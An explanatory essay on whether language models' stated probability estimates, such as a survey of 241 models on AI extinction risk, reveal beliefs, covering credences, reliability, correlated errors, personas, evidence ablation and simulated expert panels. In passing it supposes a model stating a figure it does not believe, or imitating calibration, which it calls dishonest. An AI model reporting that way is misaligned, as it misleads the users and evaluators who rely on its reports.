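# What a language model's stated estimates and rationales show about its beliefs

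## From a stated number to a claim about belief

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a user asks one how likely an event is, it usually gives a number, often with a range and a few sentences of reasons. Researchers who evaluate these models commonly treat such output as a sign of how confident the model is. Philosophers call a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, a *credence*. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that when researchers attribute credences to models, they generally mean it literally. Whether researchers are right to attribute credences literally depends on how much a stated number can show about the model that produced it.

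### One question, 241 models

In November 2026, Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, asked 241 models from 33 developers how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

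Every call used the same English prompt, with no web access. The prompt asked, in order, for a best estimate, the bounds of a 90% interval, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a brief explanation. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they generate before answering. Kauk queried each model five times at every available reasoning setting and analyzed 3,210 valid answers.

At their default settings, the models gave a median of 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question gave a lower median, 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Human answers also vary with the question's wording and with who is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which describes the researcher survey, reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk above 10%, depending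 on which of three versions of the question they received. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who answered an adapted version before an event they attended at Harvard.

The models' answers also agreed on the cause, with 88% of those at default settings naming loss of control over AI. More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. Extra reasoning hardly changed the estimate but raised the upper bound of the interval.

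Kauk lists as a limitation of the study that "model outputs are not beliefs", and thinks the 10% figure likely reflects training data, including published expert polls, and developers' choices in aligning the models. About 18% of the explanations contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "forecaster". The survey therefore measured the models' *expressed estimates*, the probabilities they stated in answer to a particular prompt. A *latent belief* would be a state that investigators do not observe directly but infer to explain what a model outputs and does.

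### How a model comes to print "0.10"

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the *context*, which is the prompt plus any tokens the model has already generated, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Each probability estimates how likely that token is to come next. Software then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities (this is *sampling*), appends it to the context, and runs the network again. Printing "0.10" may require repeating this several times. Because sampling is random, the same model can print 0.10 on one run and 0.05 on the next.

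Users can change the lottery without touching the network. The main dial is *temperature*, T. If the network gives token k the score x_k, the probability of that token is

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T).

Suppose a model can choose only between "Yes" and "No", with scores of 2 and 1. The probability of "Yes" is 0.88 at T = 0.5, 0.73 at T = 1, and 0.62 at T = 2. A second setting limits sampling to the most probable tokens. If the limit is tight enough, the answers are nearly identical from run to run.

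Pre-training fits the network to a large body of text, so that its probabilities approximate how such text continues. *Post-training* then adjusts the network using example responses and rewards for outputs that human raters prefer. A model's stated estimate of AI risk can therefore reflect what people wrote about AI, what a developer rewarded, or both.

Many recent models generate a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning text, before the final answer. That text enters the context and can change the answer. The explanations in Kauk's survey came after the number, so they cannot have influenced it. Researchers can also study a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict something from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true.

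### Why the probability of "yes" is not a credence

An evaluator can try to read a model's credence from the token probabilities the network already produces, instead of from the number the model states. For example, the evaluator asks "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and treats the probability of the token "Yes" as the model's credence that he did.

In the temperature example, a single pair of scores yielded three different probabilities. Keeling and Street think this problem is manageable, since the temperature that developers used in training (typically T = 1) is a non-arbitrary choice. Their main objection is that the network assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a credence attaches to a proposition, and nobody has a satisfactory rule for deriving credences from token probabilities.

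They work through the candidates. The probability of "Yes" alone is too low, because "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm. Adding up all the affirmative tokens helps, but some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens, so the totals for "yes" and "no" do not sum to 1. The natural repair is to divide:

credence = P(affirm) / (P(affirm) + P(deny)).

If affirmations get 0.60, denials 0.20 and everything else 0.20, the credence is 0.75. Keeling and Street reject this version too. The 0.20 for everything else may include "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express attitudes to the proposition, and it is not obvious how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one figure. Rewording the original question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can also change the token probabilities, although the meaning is the same.

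Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. In *Are language models rational?*, they defend essentially the same ratio as a definition of credence for language models. They deliberately leave out hedged answers because, they argue, "I am quite sure that p" combines an assent to p with a separate comment on the speaker's own state. That argument works well enough for "quite sure" but less well for "perhaps", which contains no assent. They also limit their proposal to what they call revealed belief. It would fail for a model that can lie, since such a model may answer "yes" to something it does not believe.

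Even a perfected ratio might not reveal a model's credence, because the correct probability for a token depends on the task. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If the task is to continue a text about the coin, the probability of "heads" should match how often writers would use the word there, which may be more often than the coin lands heads. If the task is to predict the next toss, the most accurate policy is to answer "heads" every time, so the token's probability should approach 1. Only if the task is to report the chance of heads should 60% appear, and then as text in the answer rather than as a token probability. A model with a correct credence of 0.6 could therefore assign "heads" a token probability near 1 without error. On this view, much of what researchers have called overconfidence in token probabilities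 comes from comparing two quantities that need not match.

Wagner and Abend conclude that someone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it, as Kauk did. The number the model states is separate from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. For example, a model might assign a 40% probability to printing "0.10" and a 30% probability to printing "0.05", but neither percentage is an estimate of extinction risk.

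Asking a model for a number is a way of asking about its credence, but the answer may not reflect that credence. Keeling and Street object that a stated figure cannot directly indicate a credence, because sampling selects it by chance from several possible figures. This objection is fairly mild on its own, since people's reports also vary and an evaluator can collect many answers and see where they cluster. The harder part of the objection is that nobody has described a mechanism that would make the answers cluster around the model's credence, if it has one, rather than around something else.

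### Three different claims

Suppose a model in the survey returned 0.10. There are at least three things an evaluator might go on to assert.

The most modest claim describes only the output, for example that the model stated a probability of 10% under a particular prompt and setting. The transcript is enough to verify it. The claim must specify the prompt because asking in a different way may produce a different answer. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of work that applies psychological tests to models, collects cases in which token probabilities did not match forced-choice answers, and others in which forced-choice answers did not match free-form ones.

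A stronger claim, about behavior, is that the model acts as if it believed the risk to be about 10%. Economists often understand credences this way, as numbers an observer derives from an agent's pattern of choices. Evidence for this claim would have to come from what the model does when something depends on the probability, such as how it advises a user or which of two bets it takes. A model could state 10% when asked and still give advice that makes sense only if the risk is negligible. Kauk collected no choices of this kind, so the survey provides no evidence for or against this claim.

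A claim about internal state is that something inside the network represents the risk as roughly 10%, and that this caused the model to print the number. Most people mean this when they say that a person believes something, though philosophers disagree about what would make such a state a belief. Transcripts alone are weak evidence for the claim, because quite different processes can produce the same number. The network might have weighed considerations about AI, reproduced a figure that is common in its training text, or settled on the kind of moderate answer that raters preferred. Activations are more direct evidence, but they also need interpreting. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, so the network carries information about truth. But as Keeling and Street point out, the attitude involved need not be belief-like, and even a belief-like attitude need not come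 in degrees.

A report is honest when what the speaker states matches what the speaker believes, whether or not the belief is true. A model that believed the risk to be 40% but stated 10% would be dishonest even if 10% happened to be correct, while a model that repeated a mistaken figure it believed would be honest. Nobody can establish honesty from the output alone, because the output is only one of the two things that have to match. A good forecasting record does not establish honesty either. Keeling and Street cite the warning that a model could produce well-calibrated probabilities, ones that agree with how often the events occur, by imitating a well-calibrated person.

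### What repeating the question shows

Kauk used the five runs to measure how stable the answers were, using the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between model–setting combinations rather than from differences between runs of the same combination. For a single run it was 0.54, so nearly half of the variation was noise from one run to the next.

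Averaging removes much of that noise. If one run has reliability r, the mean of k runs has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.54 and k = 5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 2.70 / 3.16, or 0.85, matching Kauk's figure for the five-run means. Averaging also explains a little of the difference in spread between these answers and the researchers', since each researcher answered only once. The five-run means had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the same reliability holds at default settings, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, still far below the researchers' 23.

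The increase in reliability from 0.54 to 0.85 is a necessary improvement. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, gives the standard rule that unreliable measurement limits what any study of validity can show: the highest correlation a measure can have with a perfectly measured criterion is the square root of its reliability. Here that maximum rises from about 0.73 to about 0.92. The actual correlation could still be low, because a measure can give consistent results (reliability) without measuring what it is supposed to measure (validity). *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats the textbook position that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity.

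If the 241 models were replaced with 241 one-line programs, each printing its own fixed number, the intraclass correlation would be exactly 1, but no one would conclude that the programs had beliefs about AI. Averaging over runs cancels what differs between them and keeps what they share, whether that is a memorized poll result or a considered judgment. An evaluator could also raise the reliability by restricting sampling to the most probable token, without changing the network.

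The 0.85 also covers only one kind of consistency. *From Prompts to Constructs* distinguishes between repeating the same test, giving an equivalent test in different words, and checking whether answers to several items on the same subject are consistent. Kauk did the first, repeating one prompt on one day. We don't know how much the estimates would change if the question were reworded, and Kauk suggests varying the wording, the language and the context as a next step.

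### What agreement between models shows

If 241 people studied a question separately and nearly all answered near 10%, their agreement would be strong evidence for that answer, provided they made their mistakes independently. There is good evidence that language models' mistakes are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Pairs from the same developer tended to share more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

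Shared errors weaken a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss for models that judge which of two responses is better. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

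n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Their ten judges had a correlation of 0.21 and so counted for about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right more than 90% of the time on one benchmark, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and the three together counted for 1.4.

The denominator is the same as in the reliability formula, which counts whatever the runs have in common as signal. Here, errors that the models have in common reduce the number of independent opinions. If the errors of the 241 surveyed models had a correlation of 0.21, the models would amount to fewer than five independent sources, and adding more models would barely increase that number. This correlation is illustrative, not an estimate, because computing it requires questions with known answers, and whether AI will cause human extinction is not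 yet known.

In the survey, estimates from models released from March 2026 onward clustered more tightly than those from older models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points against 5.5. Newer models might be converging because they better understand what AI can do, which Kauk does not rule out. The cause could just as well be that they share more training data, including the published estimates, or that their developers use similar alignment methods. The results on shared errors make this second explanation hard to dismiss. Kauk proposes withholding the published estimates from training and checking whether the models still answer 10%, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

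## What would count as a belief in a language model

Suppose a model estimates the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% when the prompt is neutral, but at 40% when a user in a separate conversation tells it to speak as a worried expert. Whether it believes either figure depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some identify beliefs with patterns in behavior and others with states inside the system, so the two groups would want different follow-up tests.

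### Belief as a pattern in behavior

According to *interpretationism*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, what happens inside the system matters only through its effect on behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this definition from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, who apply it to ChatGPT.

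According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), a good explanation must, roughly, be sufficiently simple compared with the alternatives and predict accurately across many circumstances, including hypothetical ones. Attributing a belief to a one-line program that prints a fixed number fails this test, because the line of code already predicts everything the program does.

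An interpretationist would therefore look at what else the model does in the two conversations. Suppose the user in each conversation asks whether to pay for a precaution that is worth its cost only if the risk exceeds 25%. If the model advises against it both times, the simplest explanation is that it believes the risk is low and said 40% because the user asked for a worried expert. Goldstein and Lederman's framework allows for this explanation. In that framework, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe it in *Where is the Mind?*, a model tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, but goals specified in the prompt also shape what it does.

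If the model recommends the precaution whenever it speaks as the expert, it might believe the 40%, or it might be playing a role that includes giving matching advice. The user could test this by asking it to drop the role and advise again. But if the model kept up the performance in all circumstances, an interpretationist would have to count it as a belief. Anyone who thinks the performance would still differ from belief needs evidence other than behavior.

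*Dispositional* accounts are closely related to interpretationism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, for whom people believe something if, given their desires and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were true. Eric Schwitzgebel's broader version treats a belief as a profile of dispositions, covering what believers would do, say, infer and feel, such as surprise at finding out they were wrong. People who fit only part of the profile are in between believing and not believing. A model that argued from an estimate of 40% in some contexts and 10% in others might be in that position, and there would then be no yes-or-no answer to whether it believes 40%.

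It is unclear whether a language model feels anything, so the full profile is hard to apply. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Schwitzgebel has offered a modified concept, "belief*", to avoid questions about consciousness.

If beliefs are clusters of dispositions, changing a few should shift the others. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a test of this on ten models from three families. Training a model on the immediate reactions that stem from one core belief also moved its choices toward that belief at every other level of cognition the researchers measured. In roles that the training had not used, the shift was between 44% and 88% of its original size. So the dispositions shifted together, but they depended partly on the role the model was playing. The training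 data were synthetic, and six of the models had only one training run, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

### Belief as an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behavior alone will reveal a model's beliefs. Economists can elicit a person's credences by paying for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter a network's internals far more precisely than a human brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, something that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the network uses to produce its output. Their pessimism about behavior now looks less justified than their point about access, because Smolin and Wilder have since found that a single inferred degree of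 belief predicts many of a capable model's hypothetical decisions.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is *accuracy*. A probe's readings of the representation should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed accurate, but their data contained no negated sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

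*Coherence* requires the values to fit together. A representation that gave 10% to "AI will cause human extinction" and 70% to "AI will not cause human extinction" would fail, because the two should add up to 100%. It would also fail if rewording a sentence changed the value, or if it worked for two sentences separately but not for the sentence that joins them with "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Herrmann and Levinstein warn, however, that a representation can pass while tracking something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe.

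*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the representation works across topics. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity even within one topic. The direction in activation space that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positively and negatively worded statements.

The last standard is *use*, which requires the network to rely on the representation to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers then alter the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the representation guides the output, the model should switch to the newspaper. If it still recommends the umbrella, it probably wasn't using the representation, even if a probe could read it well.

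Real interventions may succeed only partly. Chalmers describes work in which researchers edited a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as someone who believed the tower was there would. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

These standards are even harder to apply to a forecast about AI. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence within the next decade" from accuracy tests, because nobody has settled them. An evaluator would have to test a probe on settled facts and assume, based on uniformity, that it also works for extinction risk. But properties that coincide on settled facts can differ on open questions. A probe that had actually learned to detect what scientists accept would do well on claims about penguins, but on AI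 risk it might only recover what surveys of experts had reported.

Beliefs can also be held with different degrees of confidence. Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes with entries such as "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win". Such an entry for extinction risk would reveal much about what a model believes, but current methods cannot produce one. He notes that probes can separate true from false but do not obviously extend to probabilities. He also distinguishes attitudes stored in a network's weights from those active in its activations at a given moment. A model might have no stored estimate of extinction risk and form one only when someone asks.

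On a representational account, then, the question in the example is whether an internal state changes with the stated number. Research on how models represent truth and falsity gives conflicting hints. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the main result of *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is that playing convincing historical roles left a model's representations of truth largely intact. That would suggest the model says 40% while its internal estimate stays the same. But according to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Claims relevant to the conversation could change in this way, and the worried expert is talking about AI risk, but generic information mostly kept its status. We don't know which result would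 apply to a probability.

### Doubts about belief talk

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has urged caution about describing models in these terms. In a 2022 paper that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, he writes that a bare-bones language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favored humans who reproduced, yet humans track the truth in at least some areas as a by-product. Similarly, a network trained to predict text might track the truth because doing so improves its predictions.

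This reply shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model may have no representation that meets their standards, and they think it would then probably not be useful to describe the model as having beliefs.

In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues suggested instead that we understand chatbots as playing roles. On this view, the 10% has no special status, because a neutral prompt also elicits a character, the helpful assistant that developers have trained the model to play, and 10% is that character's answer. If every answer comes from some role, evaluators cannot find the model's own opinion by removing the roles.

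Chalmers offers a way to study language models without settling the dispute. A thermostat represents the temperature and has a target, though it may not have beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. Researchers could look for states with similarly minimal requirements in language models, which he calls *generalized propositional attitudes*, and use them to explain what the models do. An evaluator who found such a state could say that the network represents the risk as 10%, while leaving open whether the model believes it.

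### Keeling and Street on credences

Keeling and Street argue more specifically that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to language models. They rule out two alternatives. One is that calling a model 75% confident is shorthand for token probabilities, but researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, not only in claims about which word comes next. The other is that researchers just want useful numbers, whether or not those numbers reflect anything in the model. They reply to the second that many researchers say they are trying to build honest models, and that these researchers distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

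That is good evidence about the researchers they quote, but practice varies. Kauk collected thousands of estimates but denied that they were beliefs. Keeling and Street also reject the economists' reading, which derives credences from choices, partly because researchers were not citing choices as evidence. Smolin and Wilder now do, though they leave open whether interpretationism is right about the nature of belief. Two papers that mention a model's beliefs may therefore make different claims.

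If researchers do mean the attributions literally, they can be true only if models have credences. Keeling and Street understand a credence as a state that plays the same causal role in a model as in a person, whatever the system is made of. They put little weight on models' own reports, since a system trained to mimic human language could talk about its confidence without having any. They find it more promising to argue that credences explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment using text commands and then describe the layout. It may do this using internal states that represent how likely various layouts are, but Keeling and Street point out that it may instead have learned statistical patterns in language that are enough to produce the right words.

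A language model can both exploit patterns in language and represent what the language is about, because representing the subject is one way to exploit the patterns. Chalmers describes an example in which researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When they altered the activations so that a black tile registered as white, the network made moves better suited to the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network has a state that works like a belief about the board.

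It is weaker evidence for a credence, because the model represented the tile as black or white, not as 70% likely to be black. Probes for truth have the same limitation, and Keeling and Street add that such a probe could succeed by detecting desires, if the model's desires happened to correlate with the truth. Their conclusion that credences in language models are plausible but unproven still seems right.

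Finally, they ask whether current methods would find a model's credences if it had them. Besides stated figures and token probabilities, researchers use the consistency of answers. If a model is asked 100 times who directed *Fight Club* and answers David Fincher 95 times, they might infer a confidence of about 95%. With ordinary sampling, though, the frequencies approach the probabilities that the network assigns to the possible answers. Counting answers is therefore a slow way to measure token probabilities, and it has the same problem that these are probabilities of tokens rather than of propositions. Sampling from the full distribution at the training temperature avoids distorting the frequencies, but here too nobody has described a mechanism that links the answers to a credence.

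One could reply that nobody has a complete account of how people turn credences into reports either, and we still learn a lot by asking them. Smolin and Wilder offer a more direct reply, having found that stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the belief they had inferred from a model's answers to many prompts, especially for capable models. An interpretationist can take this as evidence that stated probabilities reflect credences. It does not answer Keeling and Street, because they ask about a state that causes the outputs, and the inferred belief is a summary of outputs.

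### Which entity has the belief?

"The model" can refer to the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the weights at work in one conversation, or the character that seems to be speaking. An evaluator who attributes a belief to the model needs to say which one they mean.

Beckmann and Butlin note that Chalmers and, separately, Goldstein and Lederman reject the weights as the thing that holds the beliefs, partly because the weights produce very different behavior in different contexts. The same weights produced both the 10% and the 40%, for example. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process successive parts of one conversation in different states, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

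Many philosophers therefore favor the *instance*, meaning the model as it runs on a single conversation, whichever machines do the computing. The two figures in the example then come from different instances, which can disagree without either contradicting itself, as two people can. Jonathan Birch objects that successive steps of a conversation share only a transcript and similar weights, which he thinks is too little to make a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the network also carries information forward in its activations. When Claude completed a rhyming couplet, for example, a feature representing the word "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. But they also say that the same model can rebuild its activations almost exactly from the transcript, so Birch could reply that the continuity still comes from the transcript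 and weights.

An instance can also change character partway through a conversation. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, a conversation about the model's own experience gradually drew it away from its usual assistant character until it claimed to be conscious. In a small follow-up, they edited the activations stored from such a conversation and then asked the model who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials without the edit and a "language model" in all ten with it.

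They take results like these as support for locating minds in *personas*, which are stable characters with their own beliefs and values. On one version of this view, each persona exists within a single conversation. On another, the same persona can be present in many conversations at once. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) objects that researchers may have found what controls a character trait, in this case sycophancy, without having found the boundaries of a single AI mind. People can also change character drastically and remain the same person. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, the railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain, and whom we still usually regard as one person throughout. They leave open whether to locate minds in instances or personas.

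Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a persona from a role. They think that a model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona, because the assistant persona stays largely unchanged while playing the role. A one-line instruction to speak as a worried expert probably creates only a role. If so, a supporter of the persona view would attribute the 10% to the assistant, assuming it believes either figure, and treat the 40% as part of the act. A belief in 40% would be more plausible if a long conversation had moved the model into a lasting, anxious character, with advice and reasoning to match. The belief would then belong to that character, and the assistant could still believe 10% in other conversations with the same weights.

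## Whether an estimate depends on the evidence supplied

In the example of the worried expert, a one-line instruction raised the estimate from 10% to 40%. Evaluators also change prompts on purpose, for instance by adding incident reports or test results and asking for a risk estimate based on them. They can test whether the estimate depends on that material without first deciding what a belief is.

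Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, write down what an estimate depends on:

estimate = M(Q, E, π, F).

Q is the question and E is the *supplied evidence*, meaning the information placed in the prompt. π is the persona the model has to adopt, and F is any feedback about other answers. M is the language model, including everything it learned in training. An evaluator can rewrite Q, E, π and F, but changing the prompt does not remove anything from M.

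The expression describes one member of a simulated expert panel. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. A Delphi study typically takes three to four months. In Lorenz and Fritz's version, a language model fills every role. Five panelists receive the same evidence but different personas, such as a malware engineer or a compliance officer, and each gives a best estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. A model acting as mediator summarizes the answers anonymously, and the panelists revise them. The mean or median of their final answers becomes the panel's estimate.

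A model's estimate can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how access to AI would change ransomware attacks. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The worksheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay and a payment rate of 30%, but it was unclear whether the question about ransom size also covered victims who pay nothing. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five panelists run on each model multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz made clear that they meant victims who pay, every panelist's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. Someone who saw only the original answers might have concluded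 that the models believed ransoms would be small.

Feedback also had an effect. One Claude panelist had read the original question as intended and answered $575,000. After learning that the other panelists' estimates were much lower, it cut its own to $275,000.

On the same ransomware questions, the persona affected the estimates less than the choice of model did. In the first round, different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points, so the exchange removed most of the difference between personas but little of the difference between models. Since both models received the same personas and worksheets, the remaining difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

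### Removing one item at a time

*Ablation* means removing one input or component to see what changes. To test whether an estimate depends on an item of evidence, an evaluator runs the prompt several times with all the evidence, then the same number of times without that item, keeping the question, persona and settings fixed. The evaluator then compares the shift in the mean estimate with the ordinary variation between runs.

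Suppose an evaluator asks a model how likely a ransomware attack on a particular hospital is to succeed. The prompt includes a news story about a different hospital and an audit showing that the target hospital has good backups.

| Evidence in the prompt | Five answers (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and news story | 26, 28, 30, 32, 34 | 30 |
| News story only | 38, 40, 42, 44, 46 | 42 |
| Audit only | 27, 30, 31, 32, 35 | 31 |

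Removing the audit raised the mean by 12 points. The variance of the answers is 10 in each of the first two rows, so the standard error of the difference between their means is

√(10/5 + 10/5) = 2 points.

A shift of six standard errors is very unlikely to be due to chance. Removing the news story moved the mean by 1 point, or about half a standard error, which gives no reason to think the story had any effect.

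*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a test like this on 354 forecasting questions that came with articles. The researchers removed one article at a time and averaged three answers per prompt. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the stated probability by more than 5 points. To interpret that count, an evaluator needs to know how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. If single answers had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be about 4 points, and more than a fifth of removals would pass the 5-point threshold by chance. With a standard deviation of 2 points, almost none would.

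A small shift when an item is removed doesn't prove that the model ignored it. If two articles report the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would. One remedy is to keep removing evidence until none is left. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) does this with fact-checking models. A fact-checker that is supposed to rely on the evidence should then answer that there is not enough information. If it still gives a firm verdict, it is probably relying on what it learned in training. A sensible forecaster, however, can still give an estimate without any documents, such as the historical rate, so a forecast made with no evidence is best used as a baseline.

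A large shift can also mislead, because removing evidence makes the prompt shorter or stranger. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a study of moral judgments about pictured scenes, replaced the picture with a gray patch and checked whether the verdict changed. The study did not treat a change as definitive evidence about the model's internal mechanism, since a gray patch is an unusual input that could itself affect the verdict. In the hospital example, the evaluator could replace the audit with an irrelevant document of similar length. If the mean still rose to about 42%, the evaluator could fairly safely conclude that the audit's content had been lowering the estimate.

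### Testing the panel where the answer is known

Lorenz and Fritz want estimates of quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker defeats a certain kind of defense. They therefore look for ways the panel could fail. The panel must be calibrated, which they test on similar questions with known answers. It must also be sensitive to evidence, so that adding relevant evidence moves its estimates in the right direction and removing it moves them back toward an uninformed guess. Failing either test disqualifies the method, but passing both does not prove that its estimates of unobservable quantities are right. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with human experts and good written reasons only as supporting evidence.

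To test the panel on questions with known answers, the researchers used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for AI agents, which are language models equipped to carry out tasks on a computer. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the others, and asked for the missing one. Five panelists gave estimates in a single round, with no mediator. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two frontier models tested, the correlation between estimated and true rates ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the mean of the visible rates.

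The correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 on BountyBench, one of the three benchmarks, are high partly because the benchmark covers three kinds of task, and agents are far better at patching vulnerabilities than at detecting them. Guessing the average rate for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Among agents doing the same kind of task, the panels' estimates correlated at 0.71 with the true rates.

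The panelists' ranges were much less reliable than their best estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. They also found that disagreement within a panel shows where uncertainty is greatest, but not how great it is.

### What the agents' names contributed

To test sensitivity, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with four levels of information:

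- the success rates alone, with agents and benchmark anonymous
- the rates and a description of the benchmark
- the rates and the agents' real names
- the rates with both agent and benchmark information.

On Cybench, another benchmark, the correlation rose from −0.22 with the rates alone to 0.97 with full information. On CyberGym it rose from −0.40 to 0.92, and on BountyBench from 0.30 to 0.71. Negative correlations can arise if a panel can only guess near the average of the rates it sees, because hiding a high rate lowers the guess and hiding a low one raises it.

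Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, while describing the benchmark barely helped. Someone who had never heard of Claude 3 Opus could not infer its hacking ability from the name. The name helps a language model because its training data included text about Claude 3 Opus or similar systems, so most of the useful information came from the model's training rather than from the evaluator.

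This knowledge can be wrong. With full information, one panelist estimated that GPT-4o would score about 30% on Cybench, reasoning that it was "clearly stronger than o3-mini (22.5%)". The supplied scores did not show that GPT-4o was stronger, and the claim was false for this benchmark, where GPT-4o had scored 12.5%.

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether the models had simply memorized the results by asking for each agent's Cybench score without showing any other agent's results or description. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test. So the models did badly when given names without scores or scores without names. They did well with both, presumably because the scores showed what range to expect and knowledge from training helped the models place each agent within it.

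The panels also did nearly as well on agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended, with errors of 5.3 and 6.7 points. One such agent, Claude Opus 4.6, was released in February 2026, more than a year after either model's cutoff, so neither model can have read about it in training. But both could have learned that a higher version number usually means a more capable model, and the prompt included Claude 4.5 Opus's score of 82%. Testing on recent agents therefore rules out memorized results but not this more general training knowledge.

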